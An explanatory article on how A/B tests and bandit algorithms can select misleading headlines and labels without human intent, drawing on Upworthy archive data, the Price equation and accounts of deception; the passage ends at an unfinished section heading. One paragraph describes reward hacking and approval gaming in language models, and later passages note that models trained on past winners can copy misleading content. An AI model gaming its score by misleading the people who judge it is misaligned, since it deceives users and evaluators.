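# Misleading Content Produced by A/B Testing and Engagement Optimization Without Human Intent

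## What A/B tests select for, and what "without intent" means

An A/B test shows different versions of something, called variants, to randomly chosen users and compares a measured outcome. Companies usually keep the variant with the best score. Publishers use A/B tests to pick headlines, shops to pick buttons and price displays, and advertisers to pick ads. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of tests at Microsoft alone at 100,000 a year. A/B testing is part of a wider practice called engagement optimization, which means choosing or ranking content by measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes or return visits.

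Sometimes a variant wins because it misleads people. A headline promises more than the article delivers, or a label leaves out a condition, and more people click. This can happen even when nobody at the company set out to deceive anyone, because the score counts only clicks or sales, not the reasons for them. How fairly "without intent" describes a case depends on what the test measured and who knew what.

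### How an A/B test runs

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A team builds a new version (the treatment) to compare with the existing one (the control). Software randomly assigns each visitor to one version, ideally half to each, and shows returning visitors the same version again. The site logs what visitors do. At the end, an analyst subtracts the control's average on the chosen metric from the treatment's.

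Random assignment makes the subtraction informative because, apart from luck, the two groups differ only in which version they saw. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the analyst computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions really performed the same. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

The decision rule then strongly affects which variant is chosen. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where a team added extra links to the ads. The rule was to raise revenue per user without making the main measures of user engagement worse. The links raised revenue, and would have passed if that were the only criterion, but they also hurt the user measures and slowed the page. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per search, after which the feature earned tens of millions of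 dollars a year with a neutral effect on users. The engagement condition worked as a guardrail metric, a second measure that can rule out a variant that wins on the main one.

Many tests are run more loosely than that. Upworthy, an American publisher founded in 2012, routinely tested headlines and images for its articles. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the process. Writers and editors composed several packages of headline and image for a story, and the website's software picked one at random for each browser session. Editors watched a dashboard of showings and clicks, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and chose a package for the whole site, which was not always the top scorer. Nobody calculated beforehand how many readers a test needed. The dashboard showed a figure labelled "significance", but it came from an in-house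 formula that kept changing and had no fixed statistical meaning.

### Bandit algorithms

An evenly split test keeps showing readers the weaker headline until it ends, which is a problem when a news story goes stale in a day or two. A bandit algorithm reduces this problem by shifting traffic towards the better-performing variants during the test. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the gambler who must work out which of several pays best while paying to play them. Yahoo's front page used to give each headline an equal share of traffic for a set period and then switch everyone to the leader. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) introduces a bandit algorithm as the alternative.

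*How Headline Testing works*, the documentation for Parse.ly's commercial headline tool, describes the same method as that paper, Thompson sampling. For each headline, the software counts the showings that led to a click and those that did not. These counts define a curve of plausible click rates, which narrows as data accumulate. To choose a headline, the software draws one random rate from each curve and shows the headline with the highest draw. A strong headline is therefore shown most of the time, but an uncertain one is still shown occasionally.

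Bandito, a rival tool, adds each variant's click rate to a score for how uncertain that rate is, and shows the variant with the highest sum. It declares a winner once one variant has stayed significantly ahead for more than five minutes, all "without manual intervention", according to Arc XP's *Getting Started with Content Testing and Bandito*. In the guide's example, an editor who has learned something new about a game adds the headline "Team A Cheated!" halfway through a test. The software would count clicks on that headline the same way whether or not Team A had cheated.

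Bandits waste fewer showings than fixed tests, but when traffic is low they can settle on an inferior variant by luck, as Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) point out in *LOLA*.

### Nineteen clicks against twenty-six

Luck affects the results of these tests more than a dashboard shows. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) presents two headlines that Upworthy tested on the same article. Headline A was "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". Headline B said that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty, and ended with "But This?" Headline A got 19 clicks in 3,017 showings, and headline B got 26 in 2,974.

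The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by showings:

- A: 19 / 3,017 = 0.63%
- B: 26 / 2,974 = 0.87%

Dividing 0.87 by 0.63 gives an apparent lift of about 38%, which Sudhir credits to framing, since the article was the same. Randomization does rule out the article as the cause. It does not rule out chance, and the whole lead consists of seven clicks. The usual check is a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between the rates by the gap that luck would typically produce:

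- Pooled rate: p = (19 + 26) / (3,017 + 2,974) = 0.75%
- Standard error: √[p(1 − p)(1/3,017 + 1/2,974)] = 0.22 percentage points
- z = (0.87 − 0.63) / 0.22 ≈ 1.1

The z-score of 1.1 is below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The p-value is about 0.27, so two equally good headlines would show a gap at least this big in roughly one test out of four. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −0.19 to +0.68 percentage points, so headline B may well be better but could also be worse. A Thompson-sampling bandit with the same counts would still send about 86% of the next readers to B.

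*Power Analysis is Essential*, by Kohavi and colleagues, gives a rule of thumb for how large a test should be. Each variant needs about 16σ²/δ² users, where σ² is the variance of the metric (for clicks, p(1 − p)) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. A gap like this one requires between 17,000 and 20,000 showings per headline. Ye and colleagues counted an average of 3,569 showings per Upworthy package.

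Small samples can also produce large differences by chance, so if only large differences attract notice, most of the results that get noticed will be exaggerated. Kohavi and colleagues checked a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of web elements raised click-through by 55%. In three new tests with about two million users or more each, the estimated lifts were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. One winning headline is therefore poor evidence that misleading wording works, and showing what kind of wording tends to win requires pooling many tests.

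### What a click measures

Even if the test is large enough and the winner is real, it is a winner only on the metric. Click-through rate is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a company uses in place of what it wants, such as loyal readers or profit. Companies use proxies partly because they have to. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests with a median of 2.4 million users and still could not measure effects on revenue per user within a practical time, so they measured clicks and items added to carts instead.

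Under Goodhart's law, a proxy becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a high share of all searches normally indicates a good search engine, but Kohavi and Longbotham point out that worse results also increase the number of searches in the short run, because people have to try again. A team that optimized for the number of searches would therefore reward worse results until users left.

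Upworthy's readers saw a headline, sometimes with an image, and had to click before they could see the article. A click therefore reflects a guess about the article. Someone who finds nothing the headline promised and leaves annoyed adds as much to the score as someone who reads to the end. A considered judgment, formed after seeing what the article delivered, is better evidence of approval because it draws on information the reader did not have when clicking. The public Upworthy Research Archive contains only totals of viewers and clicks, so researchers cannot use it to learn what readers thought of the articles.

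When companies did ask users what they wanted, the answers differed from what users clicked on. El-Arini and Tang (2014) acknowledged in *News Feed FYI* that "click-baiting" posts on Facebook tend to get a lot of clicks, and promised in the same announcement to weed out stories users had said they did not want. Two years later, Facebook said in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) that people had specifically asked for fewer clickbait headlines.

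Considered judgments can fail too. A reader who believes a false headline and never learns better will report being satisfied. An output can therefore score well by misleading or exploiting the people who judge it instead of serving them, which is called approval gaming. Selection on a score can produce this result without anyone intending it, although the word "gaming" suggests intent. AI researchers use the broader term "reward hacking" when a trained model raises its score through a shortcut its trainers did not want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call it a systemic vulnerability of the methods that train language models on human preferences in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

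Deceptive variants also have a structural advantage on metrics like sign-ups. Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns* explains this with a page that combines persuasive text and a pre-ticked box. Some visitors sign up because the text convinces them, and some of the others sign up because they overlook the box. The honest page gets only the first group, and the test counts both groups alike. This argument describes a mechanism but doesn't establish how often it operates.

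### Clickbait and dark patterns

Clickbait is a headline or preview that wins clicks by withholding or overstating what the content delivers. Facebook came to treat these as separate faults, and its *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017) says it could detect clickbait better by looking for each one separately. Withholding can be a nuisance without misleading anyone. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025) cites a headline that invites readers to find out today's unofficial dollar price in Argentina, and the article gives that price. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) uses the narrower term "deceptive clickbait" for headlines that misinform readers about the content. Upworthy's "But This?" is clickbait because it withholds something, but its wording alone does not make it deceptive.

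Mordecki and colleagues formally define clickbait as "deliberately" omitting information. They had to drop that word when they labeled 3,500 tweets, because an annotator cannot tell from a headline what its author was trying to do.

Definitions of dark patterns also differ on whether intent matters. A dark pattern is an interface that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make, by deceiving, obstructing or pressuring them. Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term in 2010, later described such interfaces as "carefully crafted to trick users", which implies intent. California's statutory definition is based on the effect on the user, "regardless of a business's intent". Both wordings appear in slides on the website of the Dutch consumer authority, ACM (2023). The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022) is closer to California's approach. It links dark patterns to business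 models but acknowledges that the designers "may often bear no malicious intent", and it lists companies' ability to refine interfaces by repeated experiment among the reasons for concern.

### Three degrees of involvement

Anyone who runs an A/B test intends something, usually more clicks or sales. "Without intent" means only that nobody was trying to create the false belief that produced those clicks or sales.

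That is possible because one person can write a variant and another person, or a piece of software, can select it, and perhaps nobody learns why it won. At Upworthy, people did both the writing and the selecting. With a tool like Bandito, people write the variants and software can select among them. When a company trains a language model on old test results, the model also does the writing, and *From What Works to Why It Works* warns that such training teaches a model what performs well without teaching it why. Finding out why takes extra effort in any of these arrangements. Headline B may have drawn its extra clicks because of the mention of innocent people, the cliffhanger or luck, and the click counts are consistent with all three. Blind selection means keeping variants by score alone, without finding out why they score well.

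There is some reason to believe people who say they did not foresee a test's result. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve, so professionals are evidently bad at predicting which ideas will work. But predicting clicks is a different skill from noticing that a sentence is misleading. An editor who cannot predict which headline will win can often still see that one of them oversells the story, if they check for that.

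Misleading content can be unplanned, unplanned but kept after someone notices it, or planned, in increasing order of human involvement. For example, a hotel-booking site might mislead customers by printing "Free cancellation" beside its prices when cancelling is free only until 48 hours before arrival.

The label is unplanned if a copywriter cut the cancellation deadline to fit the text on a phone, the software rolled out the short version because it brought in more bookings, and nobody connected it with the refund disputes that followed. It is kept after notice if it began that way, but a support manager later showed the product team many complaints from guests who had expected to be able to cancel on the last day, and the team looked at the booking figures and left the label unchanged. It is planned if a designer chose to mislead guests by removing the deadline, because guests who don't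 see it book more, and then used A/B tests only to find the most effective short label.

The guest sees the same two words whatever the history behind them, and an outsider who studies the website cannot tell the histories apart either. Evidence of where a case falls on the scale therefore has to come from inside the company, in emails, test logs or testimony. A lack of such evidence does not show that a case was unplanned. A case can also move along the scale, since an unplanned deception becomes a kept one once somebody who could remove it understands what it does and leaves it up. A company that never reads its complaints can stay at "unplanned" for years and still be badly at fault for not looking, because the scale measures what people knew and did rather than how much they are to blame.

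## How selection can find misleading content that nobody planned

The hotel site's "Free cancellation" label can start as an ordinary editing mistake. An A/B test can make such a mistake the standard wording across the site if three conditions hold. First, the variants must differ in how misleading they are, which is likely when several people write quickly and nobody checks their wording against the facts. Second, the false impression must raise the score, as the label does by increasing bookings. Third, the harm from the false impression must not affect the score until after someone has picked the winner. The hotel's refund disputes, for example, begin only when guests try to cancel, often long after the test has ended.

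### Selection as a covariance

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for this kind of process, the Price equation. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced it as part of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general". It applies to any two groups in which the members of the second descend from members of the first, such as two rounds of headlines where writers imitate the winners of the first round. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

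ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, for example 1 for a draft that overpromises and 0 for an honest one. With that coding, the average E(z) is the share of drafts that overpromise, and ΔE(z) is the change in that share from one round to the next. A draft's fitness w is its share of the next round divided by its share of this one, and Δz is the change in z from a draft to its copies. The change in the average trait equals the covariance between fitness and the trait (selection) plus the average change in copying, weighted by fitness (transmission).

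The derivation compares the trait's average in the two rounds. If draft i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the first round, its copies make up qᵢwᵢ of the second and have the trait value zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average is therefore E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting the old average, E(z), from the first term leaves E(wz) − E(z). Fitness always averages 1, so this equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), the covariance of w and z.

Price also showed that the covariance equals a slope times a variance:

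Cov(w, z) = β × Var(z)

The formula has no term for anyone's intent. The slope β measures how much fitter misleading drafts are than honest ones. It is positive if the false impression raises the score, and it shrinks or turns negative if the harmful consequences lower the score before selection happens. If all the drafts are equally misleading, the variance is zero and selection has no difference to act on.

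Gardner points out that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. It holds for scrupulous and careless publishers alike. To predict how fast misleading headlines would spread, one has to put numbers into it.

### A worked example

The median Upworthy test had four packages, 14,342 showings and 201 clicks, according to Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2021) in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*. That is a click-through rate of about 1.4%.

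Suppose a similar publisher tests four drafts for each story and shows each draft 3,000 times. One draft in ten overpromises without its writer noticing. Readers click on overpromising drafts 1.3% of the time and on the others 1.0% of the time, and the publisher keeps whichever draft gets the most clicks.

An honest draft gets 30 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4. An overpromising draft gets 39, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the click counts follow bell curves, one overpromising draft gets more clicks than all three honest drafts it competes with 72% of the time, compared with 25% if the winner were picked at random. The table adds up the possible cases.

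| Overpromising drafts among the four | Chance that one of them wins | Share of tests, first round | Share of tests, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.6% | 30.1% |
| One | 72% | 29.2% | 42.1% |
| Two | 92% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| Three | 98% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Four | 100% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Overpromising share of winners | | 26% | 56% |

So 10% of the drafts overpromise in the first round, but 26% of the winners do. If the writers then imitate the winners, 26% of the drafts in the second round overpromise, as do 56% of the winners. In a third round, 88% of the winners would overpromise. A language model trained on past winners could copy them in the same way.

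Price's equation gives the same totals. In the first round, the slope is 1.77 and the variance is 0.09. Their product, 0.16, is the rise from 10% to 26%. In the second round, the slope falls to 1.58 because overpromising drafts now often compete with each other, but the variance more than doubles to 0.19, so the rise is larger, at 0.30.

These figures ignore the fact that clicks come in whole numbers and can tie, but accounting for this changes either result by less than a percentage point. The simplifications about people matter more. The example treats the four drafts as independent, although the same careless writer may have produced all of them. It also assumes that every honest draft has the same appeal, that the publisher always picks the top scorer (Upworthy's editors did not), and that writers copy winners exactly as often as they win. The 30% advantage in clicks is another assumption,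 and only archives of real headline tests can show how realistic it is.

An editor could intervene at the copying stage, which the transmission term describes, by correcting some of the imitations that overpromise. To hold the share of overpromising drafts at 10% in the second round, the editor would have to correct about 61% of those imitations. If writers exaggerate what they copy, the transmission term is positive and the drift toward overpromising is faster.

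The publisher could easily miss this. The average gap between an overpromising draft and an honest one is 9 clicks, and luck alone typically produces a gap of about 8. In a single test, an overpromising draft would beat a given honest rival by a statistically significant margin only about 19% of the time. An editor who studied the tests one by one would seldom find good evidence that overpromising attracts more clicks, even as it came to dominate the site.

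### What weakens selection

Smaller samples weaken selection because more of the tests are decided by luck. With 500 showings per draft instead of 3,000, the share of first-round winners that overpromise drops from 26% to about 17%. Testing two drafts at a time, with 3,000 showings each, also gives about 17%. Testing ten would give a little over 40%, because a test with more drafts is more likely to include one that overpromises.

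Real tests often end in a near tie. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) examined 1,695 Upworthy tests in which every headline had at least 3,000 showings. The leading headline was significantly ahead of the runner-up in 399 tests and, by a stricter standard, significantly ahead of every rival in 190. These counts may be too high, because Upworthy's editors could see the results during a test and decide when to stop it.

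Good honest drafts weaken selection for misleading ones too. Suppose one of the four drafts is always an honest headline with a true click-through rate of 1.5%, and only the other three can overpromise. Overpromising drafts then make up 7.5% of the entries and about 7% of the winners, so selection no longer favours them. They still beat the average honest draft, but to win the test they have to beat the best one. A publisher with talented headline writers therefore has some protection, even if it never checks for accuracy.

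The advantage of overpromising also disappears if the score accounts for enough of the harm to readers. For example, if readers left the article within a few seconds after 23% of clicks on overpromising drafts but never after clicks on honest ones, and the software ignored those clicks, both kinds would score 1.0%.

Selection can also run out of honest drafts to replace, because few remain once 88% of the winners overpromise and writers copy them. In a preliminary simulation of headlines spreading through a social network, Ottaviani and colleagues found that adding an A/B tester made the content more uniform. Readers may also learn to discount the promises once most headlines make them, so exaggeration would attract fewer clicks. But that happens slowly, and a publisher that stops exaggerating shares the benefit with competitors that continue.

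### The winner's curse

A winning variant usually looks better in its test than it really is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Scores depend on both quality and luck, so the variant with the top score is likely to have been lucky. If all four drafts are honest and have a true click-through rate of 1.0%, the top score will still be about 1.19% on average. When the publisher shows the winner to everyone, its rate falls back to 1.0%.

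Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two versions of the winner's curse and connect them to regret, the loss from not choosing the best variant. Suppose an honest draft with a true rate of 1.0% scores 1.4% by chance and beats an overpromising draft with a true rate of 1.3%. The winning score is 0.4 percentage points above the winner's own true rate (the selective winner's curse) and 0.1 points above the best draft's true rate (the global winner's curse). The difference between the two curses is the regret, 0.3 points. Regret depends only on the metric, so by this standard publishing the honest draft was an error.

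Companies that launch everything above some threshold have a similar problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a correction that combines each result with prior information about how large such effects tend to be. Another remedy is to pick the winner with half the data and measure its effect with the other half. Such corrections improve forecasts but don't protect against misleading content. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the winner by the uncorrected averages, which would select the same headline as before.

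The winner's curse makes the effects of misleading variants harder to notice, although it doesn't favour those variants, since an honest draft is as likely to be lucky as a dishonest one. A team that expects clicks to fall after every launch may attribute a fall to statistics when readers have started to distrust the headlines. And a team that believes its winning label raised bookings by 19%, when the true figure is close to zero, will be reluctant to drop the label when somebody complains.

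### Creators who compete for engagement

The writers in the worked example do not know that they are overpromising. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), by contrast, studies creators who know how users will react and plan accordingly. Its model is a game between two or more creators on a platform that recommends one item to each user.

Each creator first decides how much to invest in quality and how many gaming tricks, such as a sensational title, to use. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so at a lower cost. Quality makes the item more valuable to users, while tricks make it less valuable. The platform then recommends to each arriving user the item with the highest engagement among those the user would rather consume than skip. That item's creator earns 1, and every creator pays production costs, whether or not anyone sees their work.

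In the simplest version, the formulas are:

- User's utility = quality − gaming / t + α
- Engagement = quality + gaming
- Creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

The user's tolerance for tricks is t, the value of an item made with no effort is α, and the effort a trick takes is γ, which is below 1.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that there is always a Nash equilibrium in which all the creators randomize in the same way. In a Nash equilibrium, no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. Randomizing makes sense because a rival could narrowly outbid any predictable choice.

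When all users have the same tolerance and tricks cost something to produce, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer, because users can leave. A creator who wants more engagement first adds tricks, which cost less to produce than quality, until the user is barely willing to stay. After that, each additional trick has to come with enough extra quality to keep the user. For example, let t and α be 1 and γ be 0.1. A creator can get an engagement of 1 with 1 unit of tricks and no quality, at a cost of 0.1. An engagement of 2 takes 1.5 units of tricks and 0.5 of quality, and costs 0.65. If users differ in tolerance, the same pattern holds among the items aimed at each type of user, but not necessarily across all items.

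Immorlica and colleagues checked this pattern against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They used the author's apparent anger as a stand-in for gaming and the number of likes as a stand-in for quality. Anger and likes had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. This is thin support because likes are a form of engagement, and angry tweets might get more likes just because anger provokes a response.

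If users are all alike and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations would, because creators add tricks until users gain almost nothing. With two types of user, either method can leave users better off. Making tricks harder to produce can also lower quality, because creators still need them to compete and so shift effort from quality to tricks.

Creators in the model know how much users dislike tricks and how tolerance varies among them, but not who the next user will be. Their gaming is therefore planned, in the sense used for the hotel label. Users can see how much quality and how many tricks an item contains before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The clickbait in this model therefore annoys people but never fools them. The model shows why competition for engagement rewards tricks even when good content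 is available, but it does not show that creators who blindly copied successful posts would end up with the same mixture of quality and tricks.

### Is it deception if nobody intends it?

On the usual philosophical account, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain in *Deception* that intention is required in order to separate deception from error. Someone who gives a tourist wrong directions by mistake has misled the tourist but has not deceived anyone. By this standard, nobody has deceived the hotel's guests if nobody planned the label.

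Biologists, however, routinely describe animals without intentions as deceptive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. To cover such cases, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception through the information in a signal. Artiga and Paternotte give his measure of how much information a message m provides about a state of the world q:

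I(m, q) = log₂(P(q | m) / P(q))

Suppose that guests can cancel 40% of all hotel rooms on the last day, but 80% of the rooms labelled "Free cancellation". The label then carries log₂(0.8 / 0.4) = 1 bit of information in favour of last-day cancellation. If a labelled room has an earlier deadline, the label raises the probability of something false, which Skyrms calls misinformation. He considers a signal deceptive if it carries misinformation and its use systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The hotel label meets this definition if the site systematically gains bookings from it and guests lose money.

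Artiga and Paternotte think that benefit and harm do not belong in the definition of deception. A white lie can help the listener and still be deception. Similarly, a false headline is still false even if the reader who clicks on it loves the article. They replace Skyrms's conditions with a functional one. Something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation or to keep someone from acquiring information, and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists, whether because a designer intended that effect or because selection favoured it. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to people: if the function of someone's behaviour is to mislead, the victim's false belief is not an accident, even if the person never intended it.

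The functional account implies that the same words can change from an error into a deception. Artiga and Paternotte argue that if a sudden mutation made some animals misuse a signal, the result would at first resemble a collective error, because the false impression would not yet explain why the behaviour existed. A copywriter's accidental omission also starts as an error. If the label then survives repeated tests because guests misread it, and other teams copy it for its results, it acquires the function of misleading guests. It is unclear how many tests this takes, but one seems too few, because luck may have decided the result.

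The functional account also needs evidence that the false impression itself drew the clicks, because a misleading draft can win for other reasons. In the worked example, 26% of the second round's drafts overpromise, but 10 percentage points of that would be there even if the publisher had picked its winners at random. The other 16 points come from selection, which may have favored something that accompanies overpromising, such as livelier verbs. A company could test for this by running a version that is just as lively but true.

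Defenders of the intentional account can reply that "deception" is an accusation, that nobody is at fault for a function, and that "misleading" describes the label perfectly well without accusing anyone. This is a fair point about people but less convincing about the label. "Misleading" covers both a typo and wording that a test kept over a dozen honest alternatives because customers misunderstood it, and the two call for different remedies. Correcting a typo solves the problem, but if the company corrects the label and keeps the same test, the test can select another like it.

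On the intentional account, a writer who believed a draft was accurate made a mistake, however often the draft wins. A manager who learns why the label works and keeps it is a harder case. If the extra bookings come from the guests' false belief, that belief is the manager's means of getting them. People generally intend the means they choose, so the manager probably intends the false belief, even if they claim to want only the bookings.

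On the functional account, someone who learned to write headlines by imitating past winners can write deceptive ones in good faith. That would not make the writer a liar. Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) explains that the standard definition of lying requires saying something one believes to be false, with the intent to deceive. Philosophers dispute whether the intent is necessary, but a writer who believes the headline does not meet the requirement of believing it false.

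## What archives of headline experiments show

The worked example assumed that overpromising drafts attract 30% more clicks than honest ones. The Upworthy archive is the natural place to check that figure. Researchers have used it to study how negative words, pronouns, numbers and question marks affect clicks, but apparently nobody has used it to study the effect of misleading readers, so its evidence on that point is indirect.

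### The Upworthy archive

Matias and colleagues collected all 32,487 A/B tests that Upworthy ran from January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015. The tests included 150,817 packages, which were shown 538 million times and received 8.2 million clicks.

Upworthy's writers looked for online material that they thought could be more popular, wrote a new article around it and drafted packages to promote it. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) report in *Negativity drives online news consumption* that editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then pick the most promising ones to test. The editors had no concept of a control group and tested whatever they expected to be most influential. The archive therefore mostly compares one attempt to attract readers with another, and many tests may not include a plain description of the article.

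Readers saw each package as a preview on an Upworthy page. The preview sometimes sat at the bottom, and the software counted it as shown even if the reader never scrolled that far. Many readers arrived through social media, and the staff believed this changed who took part from day to day. If an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could make up most of the participants in the tests then running.

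For each package, the archive gives the headline, the number of showings and clicks, and whether the editors chose it for the site. It also gives the article's opening sentence, which readers saw only after clicking. It has no image files and no field for whether the headline was accurate.

In June 2024, the archive's team disclosed that 22% of the tests probably had faulty randomization. Two outside researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, had pointed out that the packages in some tests received suspiciously unequal numbers of showings (Matias, 2024). The team's best guess is that the fault lay in a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to help a site handle heavy traffic. From June 25, 2013, the cache seems to have stored a page with one package and served that copy to every visitor until it expired, then done the same with the next package.

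Readers in those tests therefore saw different headlines at different times. If one headline ran at lunchtime and the other ran overnight, a difference in clicks could come from the hour or the audience rather than the headlines. The engineers could not remember such a fault, but the imbalance varied with the hour when Upworthy created the test, as the cache theory predicts.

The suspect period ends on January 10, 2014, and the team now advises researchers not to draw causal conclusions from tests run during it. Seven research teams that had already published such conclusions repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

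### Which words attract clicks

Robertson and colleagues tested whether negative words increase clicks. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before receiving the main data, which contained 22,743 tests with about 105,000 variants. They dropped tests that varied only the image and merged duplicate headlines, leaving 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines. They then used software to count the words that a standard dictionary lists as negative (such as "wrong" and "awful") or positive (such as "love" and "beautiful"), and used a regression to estimate how those words related to clicks, with headlines grouped by test.

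In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added about 0.03 percentage points, or one extra click in 3,000 showings. That effect is too small for an editor to see in a single test. The finding held with two other dictionaries and when the team left out the suspect period.

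It is less clear that the negative words themselves caused the extra clicks, because Upworthy's editors tested headlines that differed in many ways at once. In one test, a headline about being raped at work and silenced by the boss got a click rate of 0.92%, and a headline asking people who support the troops to sacrifice 12 minutes got 0.21%. The first headline is much more negative, but it also gives readers a much better idea of what they are about to read, so readers could sometimes be choosing negative headlines because they are more informative.

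Robertson and colleagues found that headline words associated with sadness raised clicks slightly, while those associated with joy and fear lowered them. The result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers had predicted that both fear and anger would raise clicks. Moral language also reduced clicks.

The effect of negativity on clicks seems to depend on whom it is about. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* analyzes 43,932 Upworthy headlines, some of which mention social groups. Negativity about groups that readers did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own groups. The archive has only totals, so the analysis relies on assumptions about which groups readers belonged to.

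Small features of grammar also affect clicks. Gligorić and colleagues compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. In Matias's summary of the results, longer headlines and those with "I", "she" or "they" did better, while "we" reduced clicks. Peters and colleagues found that numerals raise click-through by 5.2%.

Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested the widest range of features, covering the cognitive, motivational, affective and grammatical features that earlier research on persuasion had identified. Their 2021 draft used only the archive's small exploratory sample, and they warned that the final results would likely differ. In that draft, the features together had a substantial effect on clicks, but earlier research predicted the direction poorly. The data supported some predictions, failed to support many, and contradicted others. Some textbook advice about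 persuasion therefore seems to reduce clicks, which is a reason to run tests.

The draft also explains why a misleading headline might persist on a site that people visit repeatedly. Real readers have limited attention and, as Banerjee and Urminsky point out, may not punish mild inaccuracy, so the site may still gain from headlines that are slightly misleading. Fully rational readers would learn to ignore misleading cues, and the site would gain nothing by using them.

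Headlines can also attract clicks by withholding information. In "This is what happened when he said sorry!", for example, readers must click to learn what "this" and "he" refer to. Headlines with "she" or "they" did well at Upworthy, which fits this pattern, although pronouns also appear in headlines that withhold nothing.

These results suggest that the 30% advantage in the worked example is high for an average. If overpromising raised clicks by 14.1% instead, as much as negativity about other groups does, and everything else in the example stayed the same, the 10% of drafts that overpromise would make up about 18% of first-round winners rather than 26%. If the advantage were only 2.3%, as for a single negative word, they would make up about 11% of winners, and it would take many more rounds of copying for anyone to notice a drift.

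Particular headlines can differ by far more than 30%. In each of the four tests that Robertson and colleagues reproduce as examples, the top headline beat the bottom one by more than 50%, although luck inflates gaps like these. An overpromising headline could therefore easily have a 30% advantage over a given rival. Studies of wording can't settle whether overpromising headlines as a group have this advantage, because whether a headline overpromises depends on the article as well as the words.

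### Other sites, other readers

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* pools more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative language had no effect on engagement, but its effect varied widely between platforms, and neither the platforms' content nor their structure explained why.

The pooled result is compatible with the Upworthy result, because the 2.3% is an effect on one publisher's audience, while the pooled study averages over hundreds of audiences. If a negative word raised clicks by 2.3% at half of all sites and lowered them by 2.3% at the other half, the average would be zero, but a researcher with plenty of data from one site would still find a clear effect, positive or negative depending on the site. When sites vary this much, the average is also hard to estimate precisely, so the pooled study could miss a small positive average effect.

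Upworthy was not a typical site, either. It was famous for clickbait and drew much of its audience from social feeds, and its tests are more than a decade old. The two studies also measured negativity differently. Robertson and colleagues counted negative words, while the pooled study distinguishes negative tone from negative emotion.

To explain the differences between sites, the pooled study adds five experiments with 8,369 participants. In several of them, people imagined looking for either credible news or entertainment, and rated how likely they were to read articles based on their headlines. People looking for credible news tended to suspect that negative headlines were meant to manipulate them, and were less inclined to read on. The same wording could make a headline more appealing to people looking for entertainment. The proposed explanation is that sites attract different proportions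 of these two kinds of reader.

If that is right, headlines that look manipulative would tend to lose A/B tests on sites with wary readers, even if the editors cared only about clicks. This protects readers only from headlines that arouse suspicion. "Free cancellation" does not look manipulative, and guests who trust the hotel site are the most likely to believe it.

The experiments are limited because they measured what people said they would read, and because changing a headline's tone sometimes changed its facts. In one neutral headline, a library was starting a free summer reading program for children. In the negative version, the library was struggling to attract attention with the program. Participants may have responded to the different news as well as the different tone. An editor who used clicks to pick between two such headlines would be choosing which factual claim to publish by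 how curious it made readers.

### What a language model learns from the clicks

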